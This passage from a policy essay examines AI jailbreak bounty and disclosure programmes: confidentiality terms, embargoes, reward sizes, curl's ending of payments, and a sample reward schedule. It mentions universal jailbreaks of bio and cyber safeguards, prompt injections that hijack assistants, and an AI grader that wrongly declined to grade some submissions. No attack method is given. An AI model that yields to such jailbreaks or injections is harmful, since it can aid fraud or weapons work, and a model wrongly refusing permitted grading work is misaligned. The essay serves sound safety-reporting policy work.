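This is a reason for a shorter wait before publication, but only if the flaw is confined to one company's model. A competitor's model may have the same weakness but no new classifier. Models that people have downloaded can't be repaired remotely.

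### Warning other companies

Suppose the tester's trick for getting fraudulent bank messages also works on three competitors' models. Anthropic asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected company. This leaves the choice to the researcher, who must also do the work. Notifying a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

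The company that gets the first report could warn the others, but doing so would help its competitors. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with each other. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that developers need a process for disclosing risks and remedies to each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much members use the agreement.

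Several other arrangements exist or have been proposed, and by summer 2026 they had reached different stages:

| Arrangement | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center | Reviews reports and contacts affected companies | Operating, including for some AI flaws |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Lets member companies share findings | Agreed, but outsiders can't see how much members use it |
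| Fable 5 cyber programme | Takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in one model | Operating |
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale | Grades cyber jailbreaks | Early draft |
| FLARE-AI | Turns one form into a report for many recipients | Public demonstration, delivering to a few organizations |
| Independent clearing house for jailbreaks | Would grade reports, coordinate repairs and pay researchers | Proposal |

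The CERT Coordination Center has handled software flaws since 1988. Researchers report flaws to it through VINCE, an online platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the centre's experts and a specialist AI team review each report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a public catalogue number and publish a note about it. Because the centre has no product to protect, it can warn a company's competitors, and no single company can keep the finding secret.

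This model should work well for a flaw such as a prompt injection that affects several coding assistants, because each maker has a product to repair and customers to warn. It is less suited to a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain a poison, because a public note could attract attackers and the developers may not agree that the jailbreak is a flaw.

FLARE-AI is designed to spare researchers from filling out repeated forms. The researcher first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If the third answer is yes, the system directs her to the authorities instead of taking the report. Otherwise it shows her the questions relevant to her case, only six of which are compulsory. It then produces a file that other organizations' software can read and suggests recipients. She can send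 the file to the recipients she chooses, or download it and handle everything herself. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report.

FLARE-AI's design is sensible, and Longpre and colleagues revised it after security researchers used early versions to report real flaws. But Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster repairs. When it opened to the public on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues said it could deliver reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them, though it connects to VINCE, among other systems. It also doesn't grade reports or follow up with companies that don't answer, so it would not by itself have got Barton-Cooper a reply from xAI.

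Sending a report to more organizations also raises the risk of a leak before the flaw is fixed. If each recipient has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking it, the risk is about 6 percent with 3 recipients and about 22 percent with 12 (1 − 0.98¹²). This hardly matters if the report is about an insulting answer. If it describes a universal jailbreak on biological weapons, the researcher should send the method only to developers whose models it works on. Until those developers have fixed the flaw, she should also not send the report to incident databases that make reports public.

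Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house that would do more than FLARE-AI. An independent organization would check researchers' identities, accept reports all year and grade them against one standard, with help from specialists. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and give the developers a limited time to fix the flaw. It would then help researchers publish their findings and pay them from a fund supported by the developers. It would also publish figures on how common jailbreaks are in each model and how long fixes take.

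This would only partly solve the problem of companies grading themselves, since the developers would fund the bounties and help write the standard. A contract for several years, with fees that don't depend on the grades, would give the clearing house some protection. Security is a harder problem, because an organization that holds every unfixed jailbreak would be an attractive target for spies. Once the developers have the details, the clearing house might keep only each report's date, grade and recipients.

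Anthropic has said it will take part in a US government clearing house for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, established under an executive order of 2 June 2026. This clearing house is separate from any independent body for jailbreaks in general, and it may not cover a chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen.

### Two programmes at the same company

Whether a researcher may warn anyone else depends on what she agreed to when she reported the flaw. Anthropic offers very different terms for two kinds of jailbreak, and OpenAI's terms for biology resemble the stricter ones. The entries for OpenAI and the Fable 5 programme follow Barton-Cooper and Gleave's description:

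| | Anthropic's biology bounty | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Confidentiality agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with the company's consent, even after a fix | Agreement covers all findings | Yes, after agreeing on timing |
| Telling other developers | Unclear without consent | Unclear | Yes |

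Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may reveal that the programme exists and that they are in it. They need permission to reveal the test questions, the other participants' names, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may store, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

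The difference between the two fields is partly justified. Once the owner of a program has repaired it and users have installed the repair, instructions for attacking the old version are nearly useless. But if a jailbreak gets a model to produce instructions for making a pathogen, those instructions are still dangerous after the company fixes the jailbreak. The test questions are still dangerous too, because an attacker can learn from them what experts consider worth asking. This is a reason to keep the questions and answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can't say that she broke a safeguard in March and the company repaired it in May.

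### For and against secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest before the fix, when anyone who reads a published method can use it, but some of the risk remains afterwards. The fix may miss close variants of the reported prompt, so publishing the prompt would give an attacker a good place to start. The same prompt may also work on other companies' models, or on a downloaded model that nobody can fix. A company can therefore reasonably be slow to let anyone publish the full text.

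But permanent secrecy also keeps the finding from people who need it. The developer of another model can't fix a flaw it hasn't heard of. A government can't tell whether a safeguard it relies on has failed, and a hospital choosing between two chatbots can't compare their records. The company that has the report can take as long as it likes to fix the flaw, because nobody outside will know about the delay.

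Secrecy also works only until someone else finds the same flaw. According to CNAS, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to test it. The institute has expert staff and often better access than an attacker, so a criminal might need much longer. Still, when one team finds a jailbreak that quickly, a company shouldn't count on no one else finding it.

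Strict agreements may also drive away the people a company wants to hear from. Moussouris asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave found mostly critical comments about OpenAI's biology bounty on the forum Hacker News, including one from someone interested in the subject who thought signing the agreement was a lot to ask. A few comments can't show how many experts stayed away. The stronger complaint is that participants whose submissions are rejected get no reward and must still keep quiet. A company that considers a finding too trivial to reward has a poor argument for keeping it secret.

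### An embargo with exceptions

The usual compromise in software is an embargo, an agreed period in which the researcher keeps the finding confidential while the company fixes it. Anthropic applies an embargo when it finds flaws in other people's software. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to publish after 30 or 45 days, or when a fix is released if that is sooner. For flaws it reports before that date, the limit is 90 days. Anthropic may allow 14 more days if the maintainer is making progress, and it aims for 7 days in total if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to refer the flaw to an outside coordinator. Participants in Anthropic's own biology bounty have none of these rights against the company.

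Those rules can't simply be copied for jailbreaks. When a software flaw becomes public before it is fixed, users can switch the program off, but the possible victims of a biological weapon can't protect themselves by learning which prompt produced the instructions. So when the embargo on an unfixed jailbreak ends, the researcher should be free to reveal that the flaw exists, but not how to use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose similar terms. Their agreements would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, allow a general account once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and let researchers tell governments and other affected developers.

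An invented company could offer these terms:

1. We will reply within 3 working days. Within 14 days we will tell you whether we repeated your result and how we graded it.
2. You will keep the flaw confidential for 45 days from the day you report it. We may have 14 more days if we show you that we are making progress.
3. During that time you may still tell other developers whose models have the flaw, the CERT Coordination Center and the government institutes listed below.
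4. After that you may publish which model had the flaw, what it allowed, our grade and how long we took, whether or not we have fixed it.
5. You may publish the prompts once every developer you told has fixed the flaw, or after 180 days. This does not apply to prompts or answers that could help someone build a weapon capable of mass casualties.
6. If we reject your report, you may publish at once, within the limits of rule 5 on weapons. If we reject it because someone else reported the same flaw first, that person's embargo applies to you too.

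The period starts when the researcher submits the report, so the company can't extend it by failing to answer. Under these terms, Barton-Cooper could have announced by the middle of December 2025 that xAI had not answered a report of a universal jailbreak. Attackers would then have known there was something to look for, which is a real drawback. But many of them already assume there is, and xAI would have had a reason to reply in November.

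The third rule names particular institutes because "any government" would include some that might use the jailbreak themselves. The rule also exposes the company to the kind of intervention that took Fable 5 offline, so its lawyers may want to delete it. They should keep it, because Amazon called the White House without any such clause, and deleting the rule would not prevent a similar call. A company that has already graded the finding and started on a fix will have a better answer when an official calls.

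The 180-day limit in the fifth rule is the most debatable. It prevents a single developer that never answers from keeping the prompts secret forever, but it may expose that developer's users to a published method that still works. A researcher could reasonably wait longer if the jailbreak helps people commit fraud, or publish immediately if it only makes a chatbot swear.

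## Paying and crediting researchers, and rewarding them with access

A company that wants favours from researchers, such as keeping a jailbreak secret for 45 days, has to offer something in return. It can pay them, credit them publicly or give them better access to its models. Each reward attracts different people and can steer testers towards the wrong work.

### What a universal jailbreak is worth

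Anthropic and OpenAI both concentrate their jailbreak bounties on biological and similar weapons, and have raised the rewards quickly. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard it had not yet released. Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 for a similar test the following May, and its current programme pays up to $35,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000, and the company offered the same amount for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the programme permanent.

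| Programme | Top reward | How to win it | Smaller rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | $25,000 | Be the first to get answers to all ten questions with one prompt | $10,000 for the first team to do it with several prompts; others at OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | $25,000, later $50,000 | Be the first to get answers to all five questions with one prompt | At OpenAI's discretion |
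| OpenAI, permanent programme (July 2026) | $50,000 | Find a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biology questions | At OpenAI's discretion |
| Anthropic, permanent programme (2026) | $35,000 | Find a new universal jailbreak that produces detailed answers | A sliding scale for detail and accuracy |

Both permanent programmes require an application and a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and requires them to have a ChatGPT account already. Anthropic sends invitations through HackerOne to the people it accepts.

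OpenAI's earlier rounds rewarded the first jailbreak. Once somebody had won, other testers had little reason to look for a second, although an attacker could use that one just as well. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, so its testers have a reason to continue. But Anthropic then has to decide whether a jailbreak is new or a variant of one it has already paid for.

A large prize for complete success can also delay reports. Suppose a tester has a prompt that works on three of the five questions. She may get a small award or nothing if she reports it now, but she may get $50,000 if she spends another month on it, while OpenAI's safeguard stays broken. A published award amount for partial success would give her a reason to report sooner.

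OpenAI (2026) leaves jailbreaks out of its public safety bounty but accepts prompt injections that hijack another person's AI assistant if they work at least half the time. This threshold excludes flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which a criminal could still use on thousands of people. The bounty also covers ways of evading account suspensions.

Finding ordinary security flaws can pay much better than finding jailbreaks. OpenAI now offers up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times its top reward for a biology jailbreak, so researchers who can do both have some reason to spend their time on security.

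Few other companies publish what they pay for AI flaws. Among the 264 companies that Piao and colleagues studied, 33 ran a bounty that covered AI flaws and had public reward information. Twenty of the 33 paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws. Of the 13 that set separate rewards, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. But no company's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a traditional one.

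Some researchers also can't be paid. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 38 percent restricted who could participate, often because of export controls or the researcher's country. Anthropic's security bounty, for example, excludes anyone living in a country under US government sanctions. A company that can't legally pay a researcher should get advice on whether it can still read her report and thank her.

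### What testers earned per hour

A maximum reward says little about what a typical tester earns. Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 gives a better idea. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get its classifiers to let through answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. It paid the winners $55,000:

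$55,000 / 3,700 hours = about $15 an hour

Almost nobody earned $15 an hour, because all the money went to four winning entries. Anthropic started the challenge without prizes, then on the third day offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The promised $30,000 would have come to about $8 an hour. Anthropic added $25,000 afterwards for two people who had passed every level but didn't qualify for either prize.

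Anthropic got a lot of testing for its money. A staff red teamer on $320,000 a year earns about $160 an hour, so 3,700 hours at that rate would cost $592,000. This comparison makes the challenge look like a better deal than it was, because many of the 339 participants must have tried the same ideas, and Anthropic also had to build the test, run more than 300,000 exchanges and check the results. Still, a company that wants a wide variety of attempts can buy them cheaply this way, mostly from people who have another income.

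Checking results takes care when money depends on them, because an error rate that hardly matters in research can deprive someone of $20,000. Anthropic used its own model to grade the answers, and the model wrongly declined to grade about 1 percent of submissions overall and about 10 percent on the fourth question. Most people ran the grader again. Anthropic later found that a better grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26 percent of submissions, and it regraded the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth.

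The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same number. A claim of "zero universal jailbreaks" is true only of an earlier test, in which 183 people spent over 3,000 hours on a prototype for a reward of up to $15,000. That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and the public challenge tested a later version.

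All four successes in the challenge came on the sixth and seventh days. A company that had closed the contest after five days could have announced that nobody had beaten its safeguard.

### Whether more money brings more reports

Software security researchers say that payment matters to them. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list what attracted and troubled them about bounties, had 159 rate those factors, and interviewed 24. Rewards and the chance to learn were the most important benefits, while reputation was among the least important. The worst problems were with communication, such as companies not replying or disputing a finding.

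Yet bug bounty hunters seem to respond weakly to higher rewards. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne data to estimate how the number of valid reports changes with the reward. The elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median, so a 10 percent higher reward brings only about 1 to 2 percent more valid reports. They concluded that researchers are largely motivated by things other than money.

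The two findings are compatible. Someone may refuse to work for nothing and still not care much whether they get $1,000 or $1,100 for a flaw. If the estimate held for larger changes, doubling every reward would bring between 7 and 15 percent more reports. A company that used to pay for ten reports at $1,000 each would then pay for about eleven at $2,000 each. Its bill would rise from $10,000 to $22,000, so one more report would cost it an extra $12,000. Unless that report was exceptional, the company would have done better to hire someone to reply to researchers.

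AI testers may respond differently. The software estimate comes mostly from modest rewards for fairly common flaws, whereas a biology bounty offers a large sum for something most participants will never find. Suppose a tester thinks 200 hours of work would give her a 5 percent chance of winning $50,000. Her expected earnings are $12.50 an hour, with a 95 percent chance of earning nothing. A biologist with a good salary may ignore almost any reward a company would offer, and a student who needs money for rent can't rely on a 5 percent chance of being paid.

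The software results are also getting old, since both studies appeared before AI tools made flaws much easier to find. When a search takes minutes instead of days, many more people may find a small reward worth pursuing, including people who can't tell whether they have found a real flaw. Parsons, whose company sells bounty programmes, admits that nobody has yet established how supply and demand for AI testing skills work.

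### Why curl stopped paying

The best-documented case of money attracting the wrong reports is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. It opened a bounty programme in April 2019. According to Root.cz's *Vývojáři jsou zahlcení*, the programme paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities before it ended, or a little over $1,000 each.

For years, more than 15 percent of reports described a real vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, told Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that in 2025 the number of reports doubled and the share fell below 5 percent. Many of the false reports came from AI tools, and some described nonexistent functions in confident, well-formatted English. If each report takes two hours to check, finding one real vulnerability takes about 13 hours when 15 percent of reports are real, and 40 hours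 when 5 percent are.

Stenberg tried less drastic remedies first. According to LWN, he added a question about whether the reporter had used AI, and people answered it honestly for three or four reports. He banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also shamed them in public, which helped a little. In January 2026, after seven reports arrived in 16 hours and none described a vulnerability, he announced that curl would stop paying for reports at the end of the month.

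Curl also left HackerOne for another reporting system, a decision that *curl security moves again* (2026) calls a mistake. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying rewards.

The number of reports fell noticeably at first, which suggests some people had been sending them for the money. HackerOne's figures also support this. Curl's reports had been rising sharply while those of comparable projects such as Ruby and Rails stayed level or fell slightly. Stenberg thought curl's higher rewards and visibility made it a more attractive target.

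By spring, the false reports had almost disappeared and many accurate ones had replaced them, which the end of the bounty can't explain. Stenberg attributed the change mainly to better AI tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, and maintainers of many other projects saw the same change. Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop* reported that curl was receiving about one report a day, compared with one every 50 hours in 2025. Between 15 and 16 percent described confirmed vulnerabilities, and another 30 percent described ordinary bugs.

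None of these people were being paid. Reports therefore kept flooding in after the payments ended, and in one way the problem got worse, because staff had to fix real flaws instead of just dismissing silly reports. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months. The reports were usually accurate and far too long. Two days earlier, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), he had announced that less serious flaws, which made up more than 90 percent of recent submissions, would have to be posted on a public page where anyone could help to assess them.

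Curl's decision is good evidence that a small team may be better off without a bounty. It is weaker evidence that bounties cause floods of reports, because the tools changed within months of the payments ending. Other programmes have had to cut back too. In March 2026, HackerOne stopped accepting new reports for the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out more than $1.54 million for flaws in open-source software since 2012. About 80 percent of its payouts had gone to people who found flaws and only 20 percent towards fixing them. According to SecurityWeek, Google also temporarily stopped accepting some submissions to its open-source bounty.

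### Poor reports and duplicates in AI testing

A company can reject a fake jailbreak report more easily than a fake report of a software flaw. If a tester says a prompt gets the chatbot to write a fraudulent bank message, a script can send the prompt 20 times, and an employee only has to read the answers. This works best when the company has decided in advance which questions count, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

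Trivial jailbreaks that work are a bigger problem. An AI tool can reword one successful prompt into 200 others that each produce a forbidden answer. In its bounty for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic pays only once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. It also requires a working demonstration and may close false reports written by AI. A jailbreak programme needs similar rules, although the underlying cause is harder to identify in a model than in software.

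Even honest testers will send duplicates. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for an October talk, traces duplicates to several people running the same tools. Anthropic pays only the first person whose report it can fully reproduce. This rule is cheap and easy to explain, but it rewards speed, so testers submit half-finished work to secure their place. The second finder may have spent just as long on the problem and will be less willing to try again. She may also suspect that the company invented the earlier report to avoid paying her, so the company should tell her that report's date and give her enough detail to recognize the flaw.

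High rewards for severe flaws also tempt testers to call every flaw severe. Stenberg says reporters label every flaw "critical" because they hope for a large payout. A company can leave the severity label off the form and ask testers to describe what an attacker could do.

Requiring testers to write the first paragraph of a report themselves, in plain words, and to answer questions without pasting them into a chatbot would be better than banning AI-written reports. Curl's experience suggests that people would lie about using AI, and a ban would also penalize useful work, since Stenberg finds that the tools are good at producing demonstrations that prove a flaw exists. An identity check before submission would also make it harder for a banned spammer to return. Bounty platforms used to check identity only before paying, but they are now moving the check earlier, according to Intigriti, where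 Parsons works.

### Credit

Public credit costs a company almost nothing and suits people who need a reputation more than a few hundred dollars, such as students, freelancers and academics. If someone who reports a technical flaw asks for credit, OpenAI will include her name or alias in its advisories, release notes and list of catalogued vulnerabilities. An alias is useful for a researcher whose employer or government might object to her work.

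A number in a public vulnerability catalogue is better credit for a researcher than a mention on a thank-you page, because anyone can look it up years later without asking the company. Anthropic accepts these numbers as evidence of experience when it vets security firms. Jailbreak testers rarely get one because the catalogue was designed for software flaws. A company could issue its own permanent reference for each confirmed jailbreak, showing the date, model and grade but not the prompt.

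Credit is also the reward that confidentiality agreements limit most. Under the terms of Anthropic's biology bounty, a tester who broke the safeguard may be able to list no more on a CV than someone who signed up and never sent a prompt. Anthropic gave more credit in the public challenge, naming the winners within days of announcing the results, and HackerOne quoted one of them, Salia Asanova, in an article.

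For an academic, permission to publish is usually worth more than being named by the company, because a paper can lead to a job. The company might also offer her co-authorship of its own paper. That is fair if she helped to design the test or analyse the results, but she would have to agree on the wording with the company's staff, who may want a gentler account of the failure. She should be able to decline and publish separately. The company should not list people as authors merely for sending prompts, because their names would suggest that they had checked the paper's conclusions.

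Rankings are better for finding skilled people than for finding flaws. In September 2025 HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest with 11 challenges in which players attacked AI systems. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 were active. About 98 percent of those 217 solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34 percent solved the last one, which had several layers of defence.

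That is roughly 74 people, and their names would be useful to a company looking for testers. But they all solved the same prepared puzzle, so they had not found 74 flaws in a company's product. Counting everyone who registered would also overstate participation, because more than half never really played.

A permanent leaderboard on a real product has a worse effect, since it rewards quantity. A tester can climb it by splitting one jailbreak into five reports, or by choosing easy subjects over a difficult one that might take three months. The bug hunters in the 2023 study cared little about reputation, so the company might create these problems in exchange for a weak incentive. If it wants a leaderboard, it should rank people only by their three best findings of the year.

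### Access

Access to a model attracts researchers who have their own questions to study. Testing 500 prompts 100 times each takes 50,000 requests. If each request cost two cents, the test would cost $1,000, a serious expense for a doctoral student but a minor one for the model's developer. Giving researchers credits to use the model costs the developer less than the credits' face value, because it pays only for the computing.

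Early access takes more staff time and is more useful to both sides. In its 2024 and 2025 bounties, Anthropic let participants attack safeguards before their public release. The company could fix a flaw before it reached customers, and the testers saw something that other researchers couldn't. A third kind of access, to a version with fewer restrictions, mainly rewards people who test other software, and the trusted access programmes already offer it.

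The company can take all such access away, so a researcher whose next three papers depend on free credits has a reason to soften her account of a failure. She may do this without being threatened and without noticing. Cash has less of this effect once the company has paid it.

A company can also end up with friendly testers without anyone planning it. Employees invite people they know and get along with, and those people do good work and get invited again. Anthropic's bounty of May 2025 started with researchers who had joined the previous programme, though it also took new applicants. Starting with experienced people is sensible, but after five rounds, a programme that invited only previous testers would have the same people trying the same ideas, and would include nobody who had recently upset the company.

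Published criteria for access help if they are specific enough for a rejected applicant to dispute the decision. "Relevant expertise" could exclude anyone. An applicant can more easily contest a rejection if the criterion is "one previous report that a company confirmed, or a written test plan that two reviewers judge workable." The test plan gives newcomers, who have no previous reports, a way to qualify.

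Outsiders should then choose among the applicants. The company can remove those who fail an identity check or live under sanctions, and send the remaining applications to a panel from universities or nonprofits. The panel decides who meets the criteria and draws lots if too many do. Its members shouldn't receive credits from the company. The researchers it chooses should keep their access for a fixed period, such as a year, unless they break the testing rules.

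The company should also let the panel check for favouritism. Suppose 100 people apply, 20 of whom have publicly criticized the company, and it accepts 4 of the critics and 40 of the others. It has then accepted 20 percent of the critics and 50 percent of everyone else, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. There may be an innocent explanation, such as weaker test plans, but someone outside the company should read the rejected applications to find out.

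### A reward schedule for a small programme

Suppose a company has one customer chatbot, $60,000 a year for rewards and an employee who can spend ten hours a week on the programme. It invites 20 testers and leaves weapons out of the scope, because nobody on its staff could judge the answers. It might spend the money like this:

| Reward | Amount | Expected number | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
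| Fee for 20 hours of testing, with written notes | $1,000 | 20 | $20,000 |
| Low-severity flaw | $250 | 20 | $5,000 |
| Medium-severity flaw | $1,000 | 10 | $10,000 |
| High-severity flaw | $4,000 | 3 | $12,000 |
| Second person to find the same flaw | $100 | 10 | $1,000 |
| Testing a repair | $200 | 15 | $3,000 |
| Credits for using the model | $300 | 20 | $6,000 |
| Reserve for disputed grades | | | $3,000 |
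| Total | | | $60,000 |

The largest item is a fee that testers receive whether or not they find anything. It works out to $50 an hour, which lets a student without savings take part. In return, testers submit notes on what failed, which a bounty paid only for success doesn't collect. A tester who sends no usable notes gets no fee and no invitation next year.

A low-severity flaw might be that the system produces an insult after a lot of coaxing, a medium one that it writes a usable fraudulent bank message, and a high one that it reveals another customer's order. The company pays four times as much for each level as for the one below, which gives testers a reason to look for serious flaws. A tester might delay reporting a small flaw while she tries to turn it into a bigger one, so the company promises to pay the difference if she succeeds within 30 days of reporting it.

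The company runs each reported prompt 20 times. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one run succeeds (1 − 0.9²⁰). If none does, the tester may ask for another 20 runs. Each tester may have at most three unanswered reports at once, which limits what testers can gain from generating reports by machine.

The company pays a second finder $100, partly as an apology and partly to encourage testers to report flaws that they suspect someone else has found. It needs these duplicate reports to estimate how many flaws remain. Two friends could share a jailbreak to collect the extra $100, so the company pays it only once per flaw, and only for reports that arrive before the repair. It offers the paid work of testing a repair first to the original finder, who probably knows which variants to try.

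Every tester gets the credits at the start, so nobody has to please the company to earn them. The company also offers three places for testing new versions early, which an outside panel fills by lot from those who meet the published criteria. Testers choose whether to appear on the acknowledgements page by name, by alias or not at all, and the page lists them by date instead of rank. They may publish on the embargo terms they agreed to, even if the company rejects their report.

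The employee's time limits the programme as much as the money does. The table assumes 43 reports that earn a reward. If another 57 earn nothing and each of the 100 takes three hours to handle, they use 300 of the roughly 500 hours available. The rest go to repairs and testers' questions. At $80 an hour, the 500 hours cost another $40,000, bringing the programme's total cost to $100,000.

The number of high-severity flaws is the estimate most likely to be wrong. If testers find eight instead of three, the company owes an extra $20,000. It should pay the published price for all eight and, if necessary, stop inviting new tests until the next budget. Cutting the reward after the work is done would save money once but lose the testers' trust.
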